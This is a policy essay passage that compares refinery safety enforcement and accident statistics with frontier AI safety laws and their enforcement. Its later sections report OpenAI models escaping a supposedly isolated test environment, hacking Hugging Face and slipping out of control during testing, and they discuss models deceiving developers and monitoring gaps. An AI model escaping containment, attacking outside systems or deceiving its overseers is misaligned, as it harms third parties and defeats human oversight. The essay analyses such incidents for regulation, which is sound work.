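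That is about 15 citations for each of the 11 refineries the state counts, over more than eight years. Federal inspectors issued an average of about 16 PSM citations per refinery, mostly in a single round of visits. California's lower rate could mean that its refineries complied better or that inspectors inspected them less often.

Staffing gives some support to the second explanation. After the Richmond fire, lawmakers charged refineries fees to pay for 15 specialist inspectors. Cal/OSHA assigned only 10 positions to the work, and seven were vacant in November 2024, a retired official said in Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries*. The state reported three vacancies the following spring. Citations rose from 17 in 2023 to 33 in 2025, possibly because the unit had more staff, but serious accidents may also have prompted more inspections.

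The California Department of Industrial Relations says in its *Notice of Proposed Action* that refineries complying with the rule have made "significant improvements in safety performance", but it gives no figures. It also says the industry still has an elevated rate of disruptions that cause fires, injuries or excess emissions. In February 2025 a fire at PBF Energy's Martinez refinery injured six workers, and later that year an explosion at Chevron's El Segundo refinery shook nearby neighborhoods.

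Compliance with basic duties, such as training, also remains a problem. In November 2026, California fined Marathon over its Martinez refinery, saying the company had not properly trained all the replacements for workers it had locked out (Gross 2026, *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations*).

Better data should become available, because refineries must file a public form each year with indicators of their process safety performance. In March 2026 the CSB closed its recommendation on such indicators as met, but it had also asked the state to analyze the figures, identify poor performers and publish annual reports. The board's explanation (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*) does not mention any such analysis.

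### The oil industry's lawsuits and the 2026 vote

WSPA sued in state and federal court in July 2019. In the state case, it argued that the rule was unclear, unnecessary and inconsistent with state law. In the federal case, it argued that the role the rule gave unions interfered with national labor law, as Legal Newsline's *Oil trade association files suit against California* reported.

The state settled in September 2024 and agreed to propose amendments. The United Steelworkers had joined the lawsuits to defend the rule, but its officials said the union was left out of the negotiations, and it refused to sign the settlement. The proposed amendments would have made several changes:

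| Subject | 2017 rule | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Highly hazardous materials | Covered in any quantity | Exempt below set thresholds |
| "Major change" to a process | Broader definition | Only changes that take operations outside safe limits |
| Safety measures already proven elsewhere | Team must consider them | Optional, but the team must explain why it rejected any it analyzed |
| Worker representatives | Union chooses, where there is one | Company's written participation plan governs the choice |

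The thresholds could have opened gaps in coverage like those at West Fertilizer. The state described the amendments as clarifications. They would have added a duty to explain rejected measures, but overall they would have given refinery managers more discretion.

The standards board unanimously rejected the proposed changes on September 18, 2026, according to *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant 'safety' plans* (Gruenberg, 2026). The article, from a labor publication, overstates the deal's effect when it says workers and union representatives would have been barred from safety reviews. Companies would still have had to give notice of reviews and consider the views of workers who took part, but they could have gone ahead without a worker representative if none took part.

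California's environmental agency had finalized similar amendments to its own refinery rule earlier in 2026, so refineries may now have to work with two definitions of a major change. Lawmakers were also considering Senate Bill 966, which would write the worker protections into state law. The bill cleared a fiscal committee in August over the objections of WSPA and the governor's finance department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026). WSPA's lobbyist complained of "regulatory and legislative whiplash" because the industry had dropped its lawsuits in return for the amendments.

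### Washington's rule

Washington took longer to change its rule, adopting new process safety requirements for refineries in December 2023, more than 13 years after the Anacortes explosion. They took effect a year later. Like California, the state now requires damage mechanism reviews and an analysis based on the hierarchy of controls. The rule is too new for its enforcement record to show much.

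The new reviews might not have prevented the Anacortes explosion. Tesoro's specialists had already ruled out hydrogen damage, and a damage mechanism review by the same people could have reached the same conclusion unless someone had insisted on measuring the exchanger's temperatures. The hierarchy of controls might have helped more by directing attention to a more resistant steel, which would have made the exchanger safer even if the specialists had misjudged the temperature.

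## Accident statistics: whether enforcement reduced disasters

When OSHA issued the PSM standard in 1992, it forecast that after five years the rule would cut injuries from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80 percent. OSHA and EPA have since counted accidents in different ways, but neither count is suitable for testing that forecast, and both are weak evidence on whether inspections reduced accidents.

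### Refinery disasters since 1992

OSHA counted 36 fatal or catastrophic releases at refineries from May 1992 to June 2007, about 2.4 a year, with 52 deaths and 250 injuries. The count starts in the same year as the standard, so it has no earlier period for comparison. OSHA does not appear to have published a matching count for later years, so nobody can use the count to judge the refinery inspections that began in 2007.

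The casualty totals are even less useful because one accident dominates them. By OSHA's figures, the Texas City explosion caused 15 of the deaths and 170 of the injuries. The other 35 incidents together killed 37 people and injured 80. The Texas City explosion might have killed few or no people if BP had parked its trailers farther away.

OSHA justified the refinery program partly by pointing out that no other industry had exceeded 12 such incidents since 1992. But it compared total incidents rather than rates per site, so the figures do not show that a typical refinery was more dangerous than a typical chemical plant.

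### EPA's falling accident count

EPA's accident count is much larger because it covers many more sites and less severe accidents. Companies reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a 45 percent drop. In the petroleum and chemical industries, the number fell from 65 to 37, or 43 percent. In its 2026 proposal to cut back the RMP rule, EPA takes the decline as a sign that many companies already had successful prevention programs before the agency tightened the rule in 2024. The oil industry made a similar argument against adopting safety cases.

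The fall from 147 accidents to 81 is too large to be chance. If the true accident rate had been the same in both years, the two counts would typically differ by about √(147 + 81), or 15 accidents, but they differed by 66.

The decrease in the number of facilities explains only a little of the decline in accidents. EPA had 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 and 11,510 in 2023, and accidents per 1,000 facilities fell from 11.9 to 7.0, a 41 percent drop. This calculation assumes that both accident counts cover all registered facilities. EPA describes them that way in one passage of the proposal, but in another it gives the same two numbers for Program 3 only, the tier with the strictest requirements.

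It is much harder to show that the older rules caused the improvement. Those rules hardly changed between 2014 and 2023, since most of EPA's 2017 amendments never took effect. Companies may have become better at following the older rules, but they may also have bought better equipment or closed their oldest units. EPA credits technological advances with some of the progress in preventing accidents.

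EPA's own inspections are an unlikely cause. The agency had only about 35 qualified RMP inspectors in 2020 and aimed to inspect about 3 percent of facilities a year, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), written by a group of former EPA staff. At that rate, a facility could expect an inspection about once every 33 years. OSHA's chemical plant program, which went nationwide in 2011, might have contributed more. Testing this would require comparing accidents at the plants OSHA inspected with accidents at similar plants it did not inspect.

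The former EPA staff also object that the figures end before companies had to comply with the main parts of the 2024 rule. The figures therefore cannot be used to judge whether that rule works. EPA can still fairly say that accidents fell without it, but the decline does not show how many of the remaining accidents the rule would prevent.

### Unreported accidents and severe ones

EPA's count depends on companies to report their own accidents and covers only listed chemicals at regulated sites, so it would miss an explosion like the one at West Fertilizer. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), filed for a coalition of health and environmental groups, notes that the CSB has investigated fatal releases at sites that the RMP rule did not cover or that were not reporting to EPA. Underreporting could produce a false decline only if it worsened over time,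 and there seems to be no good evidence on whether it did.

Earthjustice also calculates from EPA's database that companies reported an incident every other day on average, or about 180 a year. That is more than twice EPA's figure for 2023, probably because Earthjustice averaged over a longer period or counted more kinds of incident. An average cannot show whether accidents were becoming more or less common.

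Figures for the years since 2023 are patchy. Earthjustice found news reports of at least 88 incidents at RMP sites between January 2025 and early May 2026, or roughly 70 a year. According to a former board member, companies report about eight incidents a month to the CSB, or close to 100 a year. Neither figure uses EPA's definition of an accident, so neither shows whether the decline has continued.

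The critics' argument that a simple count ignores severity is stronger. Between 2014 and 2023, 335 accidents had effects off site, such as injuries, evacuations or property damage. In its analysis for the 2024 rule, EPA estimated that reportable accidents caused about $540 million in damage a year, and a few very large accidents can account for much of a total like that. A 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, caused more than $550 million in damage, according to the Environmental Protection Network. The blast was about 150 feet from a tank of hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical that some refineries use to make gasoline components. Flying debris could have punctured the tank and released a toxic cloud over the city, but EPA would still have counted one accident.

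EPA draws the opposite lesson from the concentration of losses. Six of the 43 refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in this way accounted for 89 percent of the accident costs over the decade, and EPA concludes that most of the others are managing their risks effectively. That may be true, but costs would also look concentrated if all 43 were equally dangerous and a few had been unlucky.

### Why a few accidents a year prove so little

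Suppose OSHA wanted to know whether a new inspection program had reduced the refinery accident rate, and waited four years to find out. At the old rate of 2.4 a year, it would expect 9.6 serious incidents. The actual number would vary by chance, and the usual model for rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. With an expected number λ, the chance of exactly k incidents is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

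If the program had no effect, the chance of four or fewer incidents in four years would be:

e^(−9.6) × (1 + 9.6 + 9.6²/2 + 9.6³/6 + 9.6⁴/24) = 0.038

Chance alone would produce five or fewer incidents 8.4 percent of the time. Researchers conventionally call a fall statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. To meet that standard, OSHA would need to see four or fewer incidents, less than half the expected number.

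Now suppose the program did halve the accident rate. The expected number of accidents is then 4.8, and the same formula gives a 48 percent chance of four or fewer. OSHA would be slightly more likely than not to miss the improvement.

| True fall in the accident rate | Expected incidents in four years | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 4% |
| One quarter | 7.2 | 16% |
| One half | 4.8 | 48% |
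| 80 percent | 1.9 | 95% |

The last row shows that, with a reliable count from before the rule, OSHA could have tested its 1992 forecast for refineries. Smaller improvements take much longer to detect. After ten years, OSHA would have an 84 percent chance of detecting a halved accident rate. But by then some refineries would have closed and others would have new owners and equipment, and any of these changes could also explain the drop.

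Even these odds are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the true rate were known to be 2.4 a year. That rate is an estimate from only 36 incidents, and the count could easily have been 30 or 42 by chance.

OSHA also began its refinery inspections after the Texas City explosion, so a before-and-after comparison would tend to overstate their effect, as it would for audits ordered after an accident.

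EPA has had trouble judging whether New Jersey's existing requirement that companies consider safer technology reduced accidents. In 2019 the agency found that accident rates in places with such programs were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national requirement would probably not work. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. The later view was right, because with so few accidents the figures might have looked much the same whether the state's rules were very effective or useless.

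### Randomly assigned inspections

Ordinary injuries are common enough to measure, and some of the best evidence that inspections prevent them comes from California. Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these inspected firms with 409 that the agency had not inspected. It paired each inspected firm with the one closest in size in the same industry and region.

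Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident, when injuries would probably have fallen anyway. The researchers compared the change in injuries at inspected firms with the change at the firms matched to them over the same years, to avoid mistaking a general decline for an effect of inspections.

The researchers also used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that OSHA requires companies to keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order better recordkeeping, which can make injuries seem to rise after a visit.

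Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or firms' chances of survival.

The study is slightly weaker than a true randomized trial. The researchers did not have Cal/OSHA's list of firms eligible for random selection, so they built the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms. The Department of Labor therefore classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate", though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

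A later study covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates in a federal program that assigned inspections by a truly random lottery between 2001 and 2010. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports that workplaces OSHA actually inspected had about 4 percent fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The same researchers later estimated a 9 percent reduction over five years in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023). The longer period and adjustments for comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected later may each explain part of the difference.

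Together these studies are good evidence that safety inspections achieve something, but their implications for explosions are much less clear. The California firms had an average of 34 employees and only one site each, which excludes most refining companies. The inspectors who visited them mainly looked for hazards that cause everyday injuries. A company can guard a machine or fix a ladder in a day, but replacing an undersized relief system may take years and cost millions. Refinery inspections could have a larger effect than ordinary ones because inspectors spend far more time on site, or a smaller effect because the repairs are so expensive.

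A similar trial at refineries would have too few serious incidents to show whether inspections prevent them. If OSHA inspected a random half of the country's roughly 150 refineries for ten years and did not inspect the rest, each half would have about 12 serious incidents at the old rate. An effect as large as California's would reduce that to 11 in the inspected half, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about five between the halves.

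Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. But sending inspectors where they can prevent the most injuries would probably favor warehouses and nursing homes over refineries. The CSB criticized OSHA for a similar bias after Texas City. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, also published a similar criticism by a researcher whose team was testing other warning signs, including financial trouble and violations of other regulations.

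### Small leaks and overdue inspections

Disasters are rare, so safety specialists also track "leading indicators", which are measurable signs that safeguards are weakening. Examples include small leaks, overdue equipment inspections, and how often relief valves open. The overfilled startups at Texas City would have been another, and BP already had the data to count them.

Small leaks are frequent enough that a change in their rate could be measured quickly. If they are 100 times as common as serious refinery incidents, the industry would have about 60 every three months. A program that halved the rate would cut that to about 30, a drop almost four times the size of normal random variation. OSHA would have a clear result in one quarter instead of ten years.

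It is difficult to choose indicators that are related to disasters. Injuries were also frequent and easy to count, but BP's managers were misled by relying on injury rates. At Anacortes, a count of overdue inspections would not have revealed the danger in the heat exchanger, because Tesoro had never scheduled an inspection for hydrogen damage. A count of leaks might have done better, since the exchangers often leaked during startups, but Tesoro could have fixed the leaks without making the steel any safer, because the cracks that caused the explosion were a separate problem.

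Companies can also improve an indicator without improving safety. False repair records like those at Texas City would have shortened any list of overdue work. Better reporting can make an indicator look worse even when safety hasn't changed. After OSHA fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars in the 1980s for keeping poor injury records, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled, according to Levine. A regulator that punished refineries for reporting more leaks would soon receive fewer reports. A safer approach would be to check a random sample of the figures on site and penalize companies for leaving leaks out.

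After 2007, OSHA inspected refineries in mostly random order over about four years, which gave it a good opportunity to use such indicators. If it had collected figures on leaks and overdue repairs from every refinery each year, it could have compared the refineries it had already inspected with those it had not. The comparison would probably have understated the effect of inspections, because operators knew that inspectors were coming and some may have started repairs early.

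## Frontier AI laws: enforcing a developer's own safety plan

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to write a safety plan for their most capable models, publish it and follow it. Like the PSM standard, these laws list the subjects a plan must cover and leave most of the content to the company. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. A watchdog group has already alleged the first breaches of California's law, and the state has sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over its safety practices.

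### What California can enforce

California's *SB 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started training, a "frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally.

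The law targets very rare events. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. An accident with as many casualties as the Anacortes explosion, which killed seven people, would not meet the casualty threshold. Accident totals will therefore be even less useful for judging these laws than for judging refinery rules.

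When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer that fails to follow its own framework also violates the law. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

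SB 53 does not require an audit or give any agency the power to inspect a developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law gives whistleblowers fairly strong protection, but only if they are employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway.

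The revenue threshold also leaves a gap like those in the PSM standard. A developer with $490 million in revenue and a model as dangerous as a large developer's must report incidents and publish basic information about it, but does not need a framework. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the smaller company faces no penalty under that clause if it fails to report an incident.

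### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's law but creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office will also assess large developers and publish yearly reports, according to Government Technology. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers have already cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

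Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws to require a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California may also be moving in this direction. By early October 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

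The EU AI Act imposes a duty to control risk and treats the safety plan as a way to show compliance. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice adds a written safety framework. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

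| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Act requires risk control; the plan comes from the voluntary code |
| Who can inspect or demand records? | No inspector; attorney general can subpoena | New state office assesses developers | Outside auditor has access to needed material | Commission can demand documents and test models |
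| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 | No yearly audit; Commission can appoint experts |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| How can government force a correction? | Lawsuit, under other laws | Lawsuit, or enforcement of some duties by the new office | Lawsuit | Commission can require fixes, restrictions or withdrawal |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
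| Main coverage threshold | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | "Large frontier developers", as in California | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |

Of the four laws, the EU's comes closest to OSHA's combination of inspection, citation and abatement. The state laws rely much more on publication. Akerman, a law firm, compares Illinois's approach to securities law, because the state does not judge whether a model is safe and leaves buyers and others to draw conclusions from what the developer discloses. SB 53 is closer to refinery safety rules than that comparison suggests, because it requires a developer to carry out its framework, whereas securities laws do not usually require a company to carry out the plans it describes to investors. The attorney general can sue a developer that ignored its framework, even if the developer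 reported this honestly.

### Three releases without risk tiers

In September 2026 a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to meet the law's requirements, committed the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning each risk a tier from one to three. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

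OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices match legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, however, the older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

The allegation looks fairly strong on the published facts. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but did not publish them, it may have broken the duty to summarize its assessments and their results. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its own framework. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI promised in the framework, and none has.

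OpenAI's defense also points to a problem seen at refineries, where a company can keep one document for the regulator and run its operations by another. At Texas City, managers certified a startup procedure every year while operators followed a different one. OpenAI's case may be more innocent, since the Preparedness Framework is also public and the company ran tests under it. But SB 53 makes the published framework binding, so the company cannot treat it as only a guide to its other policies.

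The Midas Project could make its accusation without entering OpenAI's offices because OpenAI's framework and its reports on each model were public. Outsiders normally can't compare a refinery's hazard analysis with its maintenance records. Publication therefore gives AI laws an advantage over the PSM standard, at least for promises whose results a developer must publish.

### California's lawsuit

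In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach and other security incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

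Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

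OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The refiners made the opposite complaint about OSHA, that it condemned a whole industry for the conduct of a few.

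The state sued for unfair competition and public nuisance. It did not seek penalties under SB 53, although the case concerns internal testing, one of the subjects a framework must cover. One likely reason is that the older laws offer better remedies. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the state wants a court to order monitoring systems and secure test environments. SB 53 provides only for money penalties. Prosecutors in the Texas City case likewise used the Clean Air Act because the workplace safety law's criminal penalties were weak.

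The older laws have low penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, so a defendant with 80 violations would pay $200,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more, as could an order that slows its research.

The investigation also shows how a subpoena differs from an inspection. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Whether or not that account is accurate, an OSHA inspector can choose records from a list and read them during the visit, while California's lawyers had to send written questions and wait, without knowing which records existed.

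Florida's attorney general also asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless it had third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a 15-state coalition demanding information from the company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. By mid-November, no developer appeared to have been penalized under SB 53.

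### Checking what developers do

OSHA told its refinery inspectors to put implementation ahead of documentation because large companies already had plenty of documents. AI regulators will probably face the same problem. They can easily spot a missing risk tier in public documents, but will find it much harder to tell whether a test environment was isolated or whether staff read the alerts from a monitoring system.

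An inspector could adapt OSHA's sampling methods. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to live monitoring whenever a model with advanced hacking skills runs. The inspector could choose five recent test runs at random, ask for the monitoring logs and check who responded to each alert. The inspector could also ask for the network settings on the day of each test and have an engineer try to reach the internet from the same environment. The inspector could make these checks without deciding how dangerous the model was.

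SB 53 does not authorize these checks. According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois's auditors have access to all necessary materials, so they may be able to do the checks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a developer manages risk to demonstrating that the process works. Whether auditors test the safeguards will depend on how they read their duty to audit compliance with the framework. BP's compliance audits before the Texas City explosion mostly did not test the safeguards.

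### Findings and near misses

The PSM standard requires a company to resolve each of its hazard team's recommendations and record how it did so. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. A developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. But if its testers recommend a stronger barrier between test systems and the internet, the law does not expressly require managers to build it, set a deadline for building it, or record why they declined.

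Developers may promise this in their frameworks, and the state can then enforce the promise. But a developer that makes a firm promise takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. The cautious wording of a safety study similarly protected BP at Toledo. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to set a deadline for responding to serious findings and to commit the developer to giving a written reason for rejecting any of them.

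SB 53's definition of a reportable incident also leaves out many warning signs. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two, unauthorized access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

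The duty to report might therefore not cover most of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the attorney general. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies is also debatable, because it injured nobody and began in a test of hacking ability. By contrast, OSHA's 2005 settlement with BP required the company to report near misses.

The reports California does receive will be of limited use to outsiders. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, and the state's yearly summary, due from January 2027, must combine incidents and remove names. If a summary covers 40 incidents, readers may not be able to tell whether ten developers had four each or one had them all. OSHA's published refinery results had the same flaw.

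### A missing technical yardstick

OSHA judges refinery equipment against recognized engineering practices, but its lawyers still find violations hard to prove. AI regulators have a much weaker basis for enforcement. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but does not require it to meet any of them.

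According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI safety by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards could become enforceable without a new law, because a developer that promised in its framework to meet a standard would have to meet it. An auditor could check a rule such as "disconnect the test network from the internet" far more easily than a promise of "appropriate isolation".

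Industry standards can also be too weak, as the guidance on hydrogen damage used at Anacortes was. Lawfare raises a related concern about a law that requires chatbot companies to take "reasonable measures". If courts define "reasonable" by what most companies do, the law raises the minimum but companies have less reason to exceed it. Regulators could counter this by publishing their own guidance or having outside experts help write the standards.

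The lack of standards is a good reason not to copy the PSM standard's detailed technical checks yet, but developers should still be held to promises that are already clear. Checking whether OpenAI assigned the risk tiers it had promised, for example, doesn't require an engineering code.

### Auditors chosen by the developer

Under Illinois's law, the developer hires the auditor. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary of the act by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the audit to the state. It must keep the report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

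These rules are stricter than those in the PSM standard, which allows a refinery to audit itself. But an auditor that owns no shares in the developer still wants to be hired again. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors hired by the plants they audited hid most of the violations. The incentive could be stronger in AI because there are so few clients. If ten developers need audits and one firm audits three of them, losing one contract would cost it a third of its audit business.

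A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would address part of this by having the government license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still choose and hire them. Assigning and paying auditors centrally, as in Gujarat, would remove more of the pressure. A state could set this up for ten developers much more easily than EPA could for thousands of chemical sites.

AI audits could be easier to verify than refinery audits in one respect, because a second auditor can run the same test on an identical copy of the model, much as the Gujarat engineers repeated emissions measurements. But if the test is poor, both auditors will get the same falsely reassuring result. The developer would also have to keep earlier versions of the model and their safeguards available, because the current version may behave differently.

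### Few developers, frequent releases

A shortage of inspectors is much easier to solve for AI than for chemicals because there are far fewer sites to inspect. OSHA spent 1,000 hours on each refinery. At that rate, inspecting ten developers once a year would take 10,000 hours, or about five full-time inspectors. Tripling the hours would require about 15 inspectors, still fewer people than many law firms have in their AI practices.

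However, developers change their systems much faster than refineries do. OpenAI made three major releases between June and early September 2026, while a refinery may update a hazard analysis only once in five years. If each of the ten developers made four major releases a year and each release took 1,000 hours to inspect, the work would take 40,000 hours a year and require about 20 inspectors. This estimate is crude because nobody has measured how long such an inspection takes, and much of the work might carry over from one model to the next.

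A yearly audit could also come too late, because the developer may have replaced a model by the time the auditor reports on it. It would make more sense to audit the parts that change slowly, such as test networks, monitoring systems and the procedure for approving a release, and to do a shorter check on each new model.

Hiring even a few specialists may be difficult. Bonta's office planned in 2025 to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on how to implement SB 53, lists one writer who has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another who has joined Anthropic, a large AI developer, and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. Three people are too few to show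 a trend, but regulators and the companies they oversee are clearly recruiting from the same group.

SB 53 also rules out local inspection programs like the one Contra Costa County runs for refineries. It overrides any local law adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not set up a similar program for the AI companies based there. Developers benefit from one set of rules across the state, but the state has to supply any inspectors itself.

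### Penalties and repeat violations

A $1 million penalty is less than one day's sales for the smallest developer subject to California's main duties, which has $500 million in yearly revenue. A company would have a financial reason to skip a safety test if it expected to earn more by releasing a model a week early than it would lose in penalties. The EU's maximum penalty for the same developer would be at least €15 million, and it grows with revenue.

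SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, and the method could matter as much as the cap, as it did at Texas City. If the Midas Project is right and each of OpenAI's three releases counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million. If each missing tier counts separately, the maximum for the 12 violations is $12 million.

OSHA's daily penalties for uncorrected violations pushed BP to complete expensive repairs. SB 53 has no daily penalty, so if a developer paid a fine and left its monitoring unchanged, the attorney general would have to prove another violation or obtain a court order under a different law. New York has a penalty of $1,000 a day, but only for failing to file required disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

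New York and Illinois triple the maximum penalty for a repeat violation. The higher penalty would help if a developer broke the same promise with one model after another. But a developer could fix monitoring in one research group and leave it weak in another, much as BP did with its refinery units at Toledo. To prevent this, a settlement would have to require the developer to look for the same fault across all its systems and have an outsider check a random sample.

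### A plan the developer can rewrite

A refinery can change its procedures, but it must still meet the PSM standard's mechanical integrity requirements and follow good engineering practice. An AI developer has more freedom under SB 53, because it can change its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

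Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing a model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack until two outside teams have tested the model's safeguards. The company builds such a model and finds that the second team's test would delay release by a month. It could change the requirement to one team, release the model the next day and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. If the rest of the framework allowed this, the company might have complied with its plan throughout.

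OpenAI could similarly respond to the Midas Project's complaint by dropping the risk tiers. The change would not excuse the earlier releases, and the company would have to defend it in public, which may deter a developer that depends on its customers' trust. Banning developers from weakening any promise would also be a mistake, because they may learn that a test is useless or that another safeguard works better. A waiting period would be a reasonable compromise. The developer would publish a weaker rule perhaps 30 days before using it, so the state would have time to object.

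SB 53 also lets developers write their own definition of when a modified model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Refiners spent years trying to narrow the meaning of a "major change" in California's refinery rule, which shows how much can depend on such a definition.

### Models that interfere with monitoring

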